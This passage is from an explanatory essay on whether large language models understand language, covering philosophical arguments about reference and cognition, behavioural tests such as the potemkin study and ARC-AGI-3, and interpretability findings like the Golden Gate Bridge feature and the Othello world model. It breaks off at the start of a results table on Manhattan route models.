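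If reference comes this easily, it can't amount to much understanding. Søgaard imagines two models that both complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door". One has connected doors with slamming, and the other has connected them with Benny. Both were trained on the same text, so they inherit the word's reference through the same chain, but the first clearly understands doors better. Inherited reference can explain how a model's sentence comes to be about Napoleon without showing that the model understands why he lost at Waterloo.

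### The case for full cognition

Cappelen and Dever go well beyond reference, arguing that ChatGPT has beliefs, goals and intentions, and that we can tell this from ordinary use. Their first premise is the observation that when people ask ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers it. Their second is that having some mental abilities implies having others. Anything that understands English questions knows what English words mean, and anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about it. Whatever knows things has beliefs, and whatever answers questions performs actions, which take intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent.

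Cappelen and Dever treat good answers as evidence of understanding, not as what understanding consists of, so Searle's and Block's examples don't refute them directly. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we have strong evidence that Jones is the murderer, even though an innocent person could be standing there. In the same way, an imaginary room that answers without understanding shows only that our evidence about ChatGPT could mislead us. Cappelen and Dever think billions of real conversations outweigh anyone's reaction to a strange story about a room or an octopus.

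Cappelen and Dever are right that a mere possibility isn't a reason for doubt, but both of their premises have a weakness. They support the first by pointing out that people hardly ever mistake a thing without a mind for one with a mind. That record comes from a world in which every fluent speaker was a person, so it doesn't show how well people would judge a fluent machine. The links between abilities in the second premise also come from experience with people. One of those links failed when GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then produced words that didn't rhyme. Cappelen and Dever reply to examples like this that people are irrational too, and that we have no reason to treat the human pattern of mistakes as special. But if models make a different pattern of mistakes, we can't assume that having one ability means having the others, as it does in people.

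### Where the parties differ

Some philosophers hold that, among language models, only chatbots can refer, because developers train them further on human feedback. Butlin defends a view of this kind, as do Mollo and Millière. Søgaard sorts participants in the debate by whether they think models have inferential semantics, whether they think models can refer, and where they think the reference comes from. This gives 16 possible combinations, of which philosophers and linguists had defended five by the time he wrote.

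| Position | Inferential semantics | Reference | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Searle; Bender and Koller |
| Inference only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
| Matching structure | Yes | Yes, because the model's internal structure matches the world's | Søgaard, in earlier papers |
| Community | Yes | Yes, through the people whose texts trained the model | Mandelkern and Linzen |
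| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Butlin; Mollo and Millière |

Søgaard then looks for a way to decide between two neighbouring positions, inference only and matching structure. One test is whether a model's representations line up with independent ones. A model represents each word as a point in a space with many dimensions. The arrangement of these points is similar enough in different languages that a program can rotate the English points onto the German ones and read off a dictionary, without being given translations such as "Hund" for "dog". Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only syntax or inferential semantics. Similar methods link words to representations of images. Søgaard calls this weak reference because it connects words with representations of things, not with the things themselves.

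Søgaard challenges the chatbots-only position by imagining a model that already converses so well that feedback training changes none of its weights. If that position is right, the resulting chatbot would refer and the original model wouldn't, although the two are identical. Søgaard finds this absurd, and it would be if reference were an ability, since the two give the same answers. But if reference depends on history, as the Napoleon example suggests, one could refer and the other not, just as a perfect forgery isn't money even though it matches a real banknote in every detail.

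Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both language models and chatbots have inferential semantics and reference, and that the reference comes from both inside and outside the model. Matching structure is a suitable explanation of reference for colour words, and chains of speakers for proper names. This seems more plausible than applying one explanation to every word.

### What images, tools and real outcomes change

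Many current systems take in images and sound, use tools and sometimes control robots. These abilities don't answer the Chinese Room argument, because if the person in the room were inside a robot instead, they would just receive more symbols. Nor do they answer Block's argument. He imagines Martians whose eyes deliver grids of black and white dots. Only a finite number of such grids can arrive in a given time, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence, and a robot could act intelligently by looking up the responses.

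The dictionary and octopus arguments lose force when a system has images or tools, because they assume it has only text. Images supply roughly what Harnad asked for. Tools let a system get feedback from the world on its use of words such as "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it. They add that this feedback mostly arrives as more text and changes the weights only if developers use it in further training. They know of no study that tests whether acting in the world changes the relevant representations.

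The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has objected that nothing counts as a belief about our world unless its holder can revise it using evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever respond with a conversation about a bag holding 999 large red marbles and one small blue one. ChatGPT was 99.9 per cent confident that a marble drawn at random was red, but lowered its confidence to zero when told that the marble was small. They argue that being told something is a way of getting evidence, as it is for people. A system that could only be told things still couldn't look in the bag, but one with a camera or a search tool can sometimes check what it is told, which answers much of the objection.

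Training a model on the outcomes of its outputs may matter more than giving it senses. Millière and Buckner describe a theory on which an internal state represents something only if its function is to carry information about that thing, and it has this function because carrying the information has led to success. Predicting the next token seems to give a model's states functions that concern only text. Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback changes this, because it favours states that help to produce factually accurate answers. On this theory, a model could represent the world without images or a body, and having them wouldn't guarantee that it did.

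In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) disagrees, arguing that human feedback adjusts a model's output without changing its internal representations much. Earlier GPT models, trained without this feedback, showed similar semantic abilities. Human judges reward flattery as well as accuracy, so it is doubtful that their feedback produces internal states that track the truth. Mollo and Millière's argument fits reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards better, at least for program code, because code that fails its tests gets no reward, even if human judges would have liked it.

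### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. We can't tell from this result how many of the others expected such models to fail at something and how many just meant something else by "understand".

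Experiments can show how far a model's success extends beyond its training text, whether the model contains a structure that matches its subject, and whether it uses that structure to produce its answers. These findings would matter even if nobody used the word "understand".

Two people can agree on all these facts about a model that explains the tides and still disagree about whether it understands tides. One of them may hold that nothing can understand tides without having seen the water rise. If both expect the same answers from the model in every case, their disagreement is about what "understand" means. Søgaard suspects that much of the dispute between the syntax-only and inference-only positions is also about the word, since both sides can see that models draw inferences well.

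Searle rejects this diagnosis and is impatient with talk of degrees of understanding. He says he understands English fully, French less well, German still less, and Chinese not at all, and that a computer's understanding, like his understanding of Chinese, is exactly zero. On this view, whether a system understands is a fact that doesn't depend on what we call it. But his argument applies to every possible program, so no test score or discovery inside a model could count against it. It also doesn't predict that a model will get anything wrong. The dispute over reference is also hard to settle by experiment, because philosophers judge theories of reference mainly by how well they fit human speakers. Millière and Buckner think unstated commitments of this kind explain why well-informed researchers can study the same system and reach opposite conclusions.

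Someone deciding whether to rely on a model's explanation of the tides needs to know how the model does on questions whose answers it couldn't have copied. They can find this out without settling Searle's question.

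## Tests of comprehension based on what models do

A model can get a right answer from memory, a shortcut or a general grasp of the subject, and a test of behaviour has to distinguish between these. For example, a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays might have memorised the test images. It might have learned that most of the pneumonia patients came from one hospital, which prints its name in the corner of each image. Or it might recognise the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes in the lungs. The program could get the same score in all three cases, but it would be useful in a new hospital only if it recognised the patches.

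If an X-ray classifier gets 95 per cent on a random sample of X-rays, it should get about 95 per cent on another sample from the same source. Mancoridis and colleagues point out that nobody concludes from this that the classifier understands vision. A language model's exam score can likewise be used to predict how it will do on other questions from that exam. People usually infer much more from the score, because they would be right to do so if a student had earned it.

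### How test designers respond

The oldest precaution is to keep the test items out of the training data. This is hard with language models, because their training text covers much of the web, where people post exam questions and discuss the answers. Researchers call the presence of test items in training data contamination. One remedy is to use material newer than the model. Mancoridis and colleagues took some of their test poems from competitions held after each model's training data ended. But new questions from an old source only rule out the possibility that the model memorized the exact answers. The program that reads the hospital's name, for example, would still do well on new images from the same hospitals.

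Altered versions of familiar problems expose shortcuts better. In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 35 is 62. In base nine, where we carry at nine instead of ten, it is 63, because 7 and 5 make twelve, which is one nine with three left over. Someone who understands carrying can work this out, while a model that has only stored sums will probably answer 62. Chen and colleagues report that even the best models overfit to popular benchmarks and struggle when testers change the material slightly. A wrong answer to an altered problem isn't conclusive, because people who understand base nine also slip back into base ten out of habit.

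*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports a test in which models had to judge whether definitions of software terms were correct, some of which the researchers had falsified. The models could tell when a term appeared in the wrong context, but they were unreliable when the context was right and the definition was wrong. An example would be defining a "unit test" as a check that several components work together, when it checks one component by itself. The models also rejected some correct definitions. The researchers conclude that the models know the vocabulary well but have only a superficial grasp of how the concepts relate.

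Designers can also invent rules that appear in no training text, or ask a model to use an idea as well as define it.

Two older tests had neither feature. In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. A machine can pass by imitating a person well, however it does so. The Winograd schema, from around 2011, was meant to improve on this with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The reader has to say what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. The designers hoped that answering correctly would require common sense. By about 2019 language models were getting roughly 90 per cent right, and researchers suspected that this was partly due to word associations.

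### Writing something and judging it

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), by Peter West and colleagues, argued that language models might be able to produce things they don't understand, unlike most readers, who can follow novels they could never write. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports that the team asked GPT-4 and other models questions about AI-generated text and images, and that the models frequently answered wrongly. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, calls this a paradox because people need to understand something before they can write correctly about it.

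That claim is a little too strong, since people can copy out correct text they don't understand. The result is still surprising if we expect judging to be easier than writing, but less so given that pre-training rewards models for producing the next token, not for judging a finished text.

Mancoridis and colleagues ran a similar check in 2025. They had nine models write five true and five false examples of each of 32 concepts, then showed each model its own examples in a fresh conversation and asked whether they were genuine. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time, and o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, did so about 1.5 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, also contradicted itself less than DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model. So this version of the paradox had nearly disappeared in some models within two years. But a model can be consistent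 and still be wrong, because it may make the same mistake when it writes an example and when it judges it.

### What a potemkin is

The same study gives the most careful account of why a test that works for people might fail for models. It names the problem after Potemkin villages, the fake façades of legend.

Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might or might not be a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function

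f: X → {0, 1}

which gives 1 to each string that it counts as valid and 0 to each that it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of all interpretations that people actually hold, including the mistaken ones. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings such that, for any f in F_h,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, anyone who gets the keystone questions right must have the concept right.

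Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the syllables go 5-8-5, and others accept any three short lines. We can then test understanding with one question, by showing people a 5-8-5 poem and asking whether it is a haiku. Both mistaken groups say yes, so anyone who says no has the correct interpretation, which makes this single poem a keystone set.

Suppose a model correctly rejects the 5-8-5 poem but also rejects every genuine haiku that mentions a dog. No person misunderstands haikus like that, so nobody would think to include a haiku about a dog in the exam. The model has potemkin understanding, which means that f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S but f ≠ f\*. Each string it gets wrong, here each haiku that mentions a dog, is a potemkin.

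Mancoridis and colleagues write F_l for the interpretations language models can have and show that keystones are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h. This condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because the argument only needs every misunderstanding that a model can have to be one that people have too.

### Measuring potemkins

The main experiment used definitions as the keystone. It tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model defined each concept, and the researchers judged 94.2 per cent of the 224 definitions correct.

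They then set three tasks that required using the concepts. In classification, a model had to say whether something was a true example, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near-rhyme). In generation, it had to produce an example under constraints, such as one that involves friendship, uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a part missing. The potemkin rate is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong for concepts it had defined correctly.

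The classification rate needs care, because a model that tosses a coin gets half of the yes-or-no questions right. The researchers therefore doubled the share of wrong answers:

classification rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A model that only guessed would have a rate of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The overall rate of 0.55 means that 27.5 per cent of the answers were wrong, as we'd expect if a model knew the answer 45 per cent of the time and guessed otherwise. The researchers didn't double the rates for generation and editing, where guessing rarely works.

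| Measure | Reported rate | Share wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generation | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 40% |
| Models contradicting their own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Automated lower bound | 0.62 | 31% |

The averages combine results that varied widely by model and subject. On the generation task, Gemini 2.0 Flash failed for every game theory concept it had defined correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes with psychological biases. Each model produced only one example per concept, so the figure for each model in each subject is based on about ten answers.

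A single definition may be too weak a keystone, since teachers often also want to see a student use an idea a few times. The researchers therefore simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications. They counted a model as understanding a concept if it then answered ten further questions correctly. The stricter keystones improved the results only modestly. But ten correct answers is a demanding standard, since a model that got each question right with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

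The automated lower bound extends the test to other subjects. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. If it answers correctly, it writes and answers five more questions on the same concept. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then grades all of these answers separately, and each unexpected grade counts as a potemkin.

In one example, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two were third cousins, since they share great-great-grandparents. But when it graded this answer, it wrongly judged it incorrect.

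Whenever a model disagrees with itself, it must have been wrong at least once. The method misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer, so the researchers call the result a lower bound. But it is a lower bound on mistakes, and not every mistake is a misunderstanding. A model might slip in its arithmetic or fail to plant a subtle error when asked to. This may be why o3-mini had a rate of 0.66 here, even though it hardly ever contradicted itself about its own examples.

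### Whether people fail in the same way

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the study has no human baseline, noting that students often memorise definitions to pass exams without being able to use them. It also objects to the doubling, but halves the generation and editing rates as well, which makes the models look twice as good on those tasks as they were.

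The complaint about the baseline is serious. Strevens's physics students can explain why a block slides down a slope without fully grasping the explanation. If some people can define a concept correctly but can't use it, a definition isn't a keystone for people either, and a model that fails in the same way doesn't have a potemkin by the study's own definition. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only with a selection of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses "anthropofabulation" to mean comparing machines with an idealised picture of human performance. Mancoridis and colleagues may be doing some of this, although it would be surprising if people who could define a slant rhyme were wrong about as many examples as the models were.

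Some of the grading is also open to question. For psychological biases, the classification task used 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists judged whether each post showed a given bias, and the majority view counted as the right answer. But people can reasonably disagree about whether a stranger is catastrophising. The results on these posts were among the worst, with 31 to 41 per cent of answers wrong. In game theory, where the right answers are much clearer, DeepSeek-R1 got only 9 per cent wrong.

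The generation task sometimes added requirements that were not part of the concept. For symmetric games, one constraint required every payoff in the table to be different across both players. No symmetric game can meet that constraint if it is read literally, because each player's payoffs also appear as the other's. This problem affects at most one concept in nine, but it shows that a model can fail a task for reasons other than not understanding the concept.

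Another way to test the argument is to compare the mistakes directly, as LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) did in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. Many people coloured the rightmost shape red instead, which fits the first two pairs but not the third.

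To reconstruct the mistaken rules, the researchers started from a correct program for each puzzle and had a language model propose small edits. They kept an edited program only if it reproduced a wrong answer exactly. This worked for about half of people's wrong answers, and for 51.5 to 62.8 per cent of those from two open-weight models, one of them tested at three levels of reasoning effort. People and models made broadly similar mistakes. Both tended to settle on a rule that was too simple or fitted only some of the pairs, and the most common error for both was to rely on the wrong feature, such as the shape's position.

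Statistical classifiers could distinguish human mistakes from those of the less accurate model settings, but did little better than chance with the settings that outscored people. This suggests that F_l moves closer to F_h as models improve, at least for the rules of small puzzles, though the two still differ. People and models often had difficulty with different puzzles, and the pattern of difficulty was much more similar among models than between models and people.

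### Knowing and using in newer models

The potemkin study tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody seems to have published a rerun on models from 2026. But several tests from autumn 2026 address a related question, and most still show a gap between knowing something and using it.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) gave 15 models 400 scenarios about people's rights and the constraints they live under. A judge scored each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the model comprehended the situation and whether it reasoned well about what the person could actually do. For example, a model might recognise that an employer has taken a worker's passport and still advise the worker to fly home. Every model scored higher on comprehension than on reasoning, by 24 per cent on average. The gap was 28 to 37 per cent for the four weakest models and 5 per cent for GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored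 4.41 on comprehension and 4.17 on reasoning. A score of 4 may be harder to earn on one quality than the other, so the size of the gap is less informative than how much it narrows between the weakest models and GPT-6.1 Sol.

*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, addresses this problem with sets of questions that need the same knowledge but require the model to do progressively more with it. None of eight models did better at the highest level than at the level below. When the researchers supplied the necessary knowledge in the question, most models got at least 83 per cent right at the middle level, but scores at the highest level ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 per cent. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge raised those highest-level scores by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. Many of the remaining errors were therefore failures to use facts given in the question.

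The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what someone knows with questions about what follows from it. For example, a model might be asked whether a shopper who picks up a sealed carton of sour milk knows that the milk is sour, and then whether the shopper will pay for it or complain. On one benchmark, models did 21 to 72 percentage points worse when they had to apply the knowledge. On another, the gap was never more than 8.5 points, and on a third, one model did better at applying the knowledge. Extra help in the prompt or further training closed part of the gap. Some of these models evidently had an ability that they didn't use by default, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only ever appeared to understand.

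### Explanations that don't match success

The same doubt applies to explanations longer than a definition. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models choose settings for two technical jobs and explain their choices. The jobs were compiler optimisation, which makes a program run faster on a given machine, and tuning the settings that control how a neural network trains. Chacón Sartori tested whether each choice improved the result and, separately, whether the explanation was grounded, meaning that the measurements changed as the stated cause implied.

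The jobs differ in how much the model can observe. Chacón Sartori defines the observability gap as

Gap = 1 − I(O; C) / H(C)

where H(C) is the uncertainty about the true causes, and I(O; C) is how much of that uncertainty the observable signals remove. If a slowdown has four equally likely causes, H(C) is two bits. A signal that rules out two of them removes one bit, so the gap is 0.5.

When the models could observe little, their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right, so they were giving good advice for wrong reasons. When they could observe a lot, they could diagnose the problem but not fix it, and their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so a reader could not have told from them which failure to expect.

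Two jobs are too few to be sure that observability made the difference, and Chacón Sartori doesn't claim that it did. The combined swing of 61 points is also imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 33 to 91). Human experts may well show some of the same pattern. Good mechanics sometimes fix an engine but are wrong about why the fix worked, and doctors can correctly diagnose diseases they can't cure. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as the only evidence that advice will work, or successful advice as evidence that the explanation is true.

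### ARC-AGI-3 and rules nobody has seen

If a test uses rules that its designers have just invented, a model can't have memorised the answers. The ARC grid puzzles were an early test of this kind, but they no longer separate the best models from people. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), an average online worker solved 77 per cent of one public set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and about 75 per cent of the people who tried a typical ARC-AGI-2 task solved it. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, according to *Results*, a list kept by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

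In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with games. ARC-AGI-3 gives the player no instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning by trying things, and then apply that knowledge to harder levels. ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The score depends on both whether the player finishes and how many actions the player needs, so a player who tries everything at random gets a very low score.

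In the launch results, reposted on the site Elektrine, the best models scored almost nothing, with GPT-5.4 at 0.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.2 per cent. By July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported a new record of 30.2 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8 per cent that month, which started an argument about what the test measured. The official setup threw away the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off the older part of a long history. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* argues that this helped to explain why the model struggled to learn as it played. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize answered that a fair comparison needs the same setup for everyone. ARC Prize now reports two scores. On the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes. On the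 adapted setup, it can also use its developer's own methods for keeping earlier reasoning and summarising long histories.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March) | 0.3% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

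The standard scores for November come from two 2026 posts by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. ARC Prize's list doesn't label the setup for Fable's 97.7 per cent, but it is presumably the adapted one.

The two columns illustrate the difference between competence and performance. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent mostly because it lost track of what it had worked out. It can't have been unable to work out the remaining games, because it had the same weights on both setups. For the same reason, some of the earliest scores may have understated what models could do. Better record-keeping can't explain the whole rise, however, because scores on the standard setup also went from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent in eight months.

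Memory of the answers can't explain it either, since ARC Prize doesn't publish the games it uses for these scores. Brute force can't explain it because that would take many actions, and the model took few. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the number of actions the model took on each level with the median for people who completed it. On the adapted setup, the model took fewer actions than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could finish the games.

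The model also used its own shorthand to write down what it had learned. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists, in order, the changes to make to the parts with colours 8 and 10. When ARC Prize let it run code, it built a small program for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a route-finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. On an ability-based account, a player understands how an unfamiliar game works if it can predict the effects of its moves and use those predictions to plan. Someone who thinks understanding depends on what is inside the model can treat the notes as good evidence, though they are still output.

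Success at these games doesn't by itself show understanding in general. The games have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and ARC Prize itself says that the result doesn't make GPT-6 Astra a general intelligence. Some of the games are public, so developers can train models on the format even if they never see the hidden games, and a score of 79 per cent is less impressive if the format is familiar. Players in ARC-AGI-3 also don't have to explain the games. A model that plays well could still explain badly, as Chacón Sartori's models did when they chose good settings for the wrong reasons, so a high score is weak evidence that people could learn a game from the model.

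## Evidence from inside the models

Two models can get the same score on a test but work in different ways. Researchers who have a model's weights can examine how it produces its answers as well as the answers themselves. They can record every number the network computes, change some of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a human brain. This work, known as mechanistic interpretability, matters most on model-based accounts of understanding.

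### Reading a network's activity

A language model passes each token through a series of layers. After each layer, the token's state is a list of numbers called activations. We can treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to a widely used hypothesis, the model represents features, such as furriness, as directions in this space. The further a point lies in the "furry" direction, the more strongly the model represents furriness.

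A probe looks for a feature that researchers have chosen in advance. They collect activations from texts that mention cats and texts that don't, and train a small classifier to tell them apart. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of learned weights and b is a learned constant. A positive score means that the feature is present. If x = (2, 0, 1), w = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = −1, the score is 2 − 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probe reports a cat.

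Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. A household's electricity meter shows when the family is cooking, but the family doesn't use the meter to cook. The probe may also have found a related feature instead of the intended one. Beckmann and Queloz point out that texts about politicians are also texts about people, so a probe for politicians may detect only people unless researchers choose the contrasting texts carefully.

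Probes find only what somebody thinks to look for. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, searched Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, without a list of concepts. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations as a sum of directions:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how active that feature is. Training minimises

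‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Training penalises the autoencoder for copying the activations inaccurately and for using many features at once. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features and used fewer than 300 per token on average. People work out what a feature means from the texts that activate it most strongly. The description is incomplete, since the team guarantees only that it captures at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations.

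Researchers use sparse autoencoders because single neurons are hard to interpret. On the standard view, a network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons, and one neuron may take part in hundreds of unrelated features. Beckmann and Queloz caution that this view may be wrong, and that researchers still debate whether sparse autoencoders find the features a model really has.

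To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital. The researchers found active features for Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the Texas features had no effect on the answer. The researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

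### Concepts and the Golden Gate Bridge

Beckmann and Queloz sort such findings into three tiers of understanding. Conceptual understanding means connecting the many appearances of one thing. State-of-the-world understanding means connecting things into facts, such as that Dallas is in Texas, and can include keeping track of facts that change. Principled understanding means connecting many facts through a rule.

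Their main example of the first tier is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues first checked that it responded to this bridge specifically, rather than to famous landmarks in general. They had another model grade about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active by how well the text fit the description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Nearly all the cases with the strongest activity were about the bridge, while some weaker ones were about similar bridges and other tourist attractions. The feature also responded strongly to the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

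The researchers then fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually said that it didn't have one. With the feature turned up, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and towers.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also describes a feature for errors in code. It was active when a programmer had misspelt the variable "right" as "rihgt" in any of three programming languages, but not for the same misspelling in an English sentence. It was also active for other errors, such as division by zero. When the researchers turned it up on correct code, the model predicted an error message. When they turned it down on faulty code, the model predicted the result the code would have given without the mistake.

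*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the bridge feature's name gives a false sense of security, because the feature is usually active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the grading if weak activity is much more common than strong activity. Templeton and colleagues are less concerned about weak activity because the strongest activations affect behaviour most. However, their experiment pushed the feature far beyond its strongest normal activity. It shows what the feature can do to the model's output, but is weaker evidence of what the feature does when someone mentions San Francisco in passing.

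A sceptic can also say that any system that predicts text efficiently will contain something that correlates with the bridge, just because the bridge affects what people write. Beckmann and Queloz reply that changing this feature predictably changes what the model writes, so it is more than a correlate. They conclude that it serves some of the functions that concepts serve in people. That seems right for recognising the bridge, though the feature alone doesn't show that the model understands how a suspension bridge stays up.

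### Tracking a board game

The best-known evidence for the second tier comes from Othello, a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT model on transcripts that list only the square chosen at each move, such as "E3, D3, C5". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. One move can change the colour of several discs, so the transcript doesn't directly show the current position.

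After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model had an illegal move as its top choice only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained version. To check that the model wasn't just repeating memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings. Its error rate was still 0.02 per cent.

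They then trained probes to identify whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. A more powerful kind of probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong, but it might have computed the state of the board by itself. To check this, the researchers tried the same probe on a network with random weights, where it got about 26 per cent wrong. Most of the probe's success must therefore have come from something the model had learned.

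To test whether the model used this information, the researchers picked a square, adjusted the activations until the probe reported a different disc there, and let the network finish its calculation. If the model relied on its internal board, it should now choose moves that were legal on the altered board. Judged by that board, its predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. The researchers also tried 1,000 boards that can't occur in a legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model's training data contained no games that led to these boards, so it can't have memorised the right moves for them.

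Because the linear probes had failed, the representation might have been too tangled to count as a board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) largely resolved this doubt by showing that linear probes worked when they classified discs as "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". This makes sense because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they all learned similar representations of the board.

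The Othello model has a world model in a demanding sense, since it represents the structure of the board and uses that representation to choose moves. But Othello has fixed rules and no hidden information, unlike most of what people ask language models about. Even in Othello, the model seems to rely less on its representation of the board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may be enough.

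### Good routes from an impossible map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can predict well without a coherent world model. Its first example is a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99 per cent of the time, because the columns are hardly ever full.

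The researchers then trained models on directions for journeys between the 4,580 intersections on a map of Manhattan. They took the start and end points from records of taxi rides. They trained one model on the shortest routes, another on the shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and a third on routes that wandered at random. The models almost always chose a legal next turn. Given a new pair of start and end points, the first model found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

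Suppose two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and are heading for the same destination. The same onward routes are open to both, so a model with a proper map should accept the same continuations for each. The models often failed this test, labeled "same place" in the table.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe identifies the intersection | Same-place score (out of 1) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
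|---|---|---|---|---|---|
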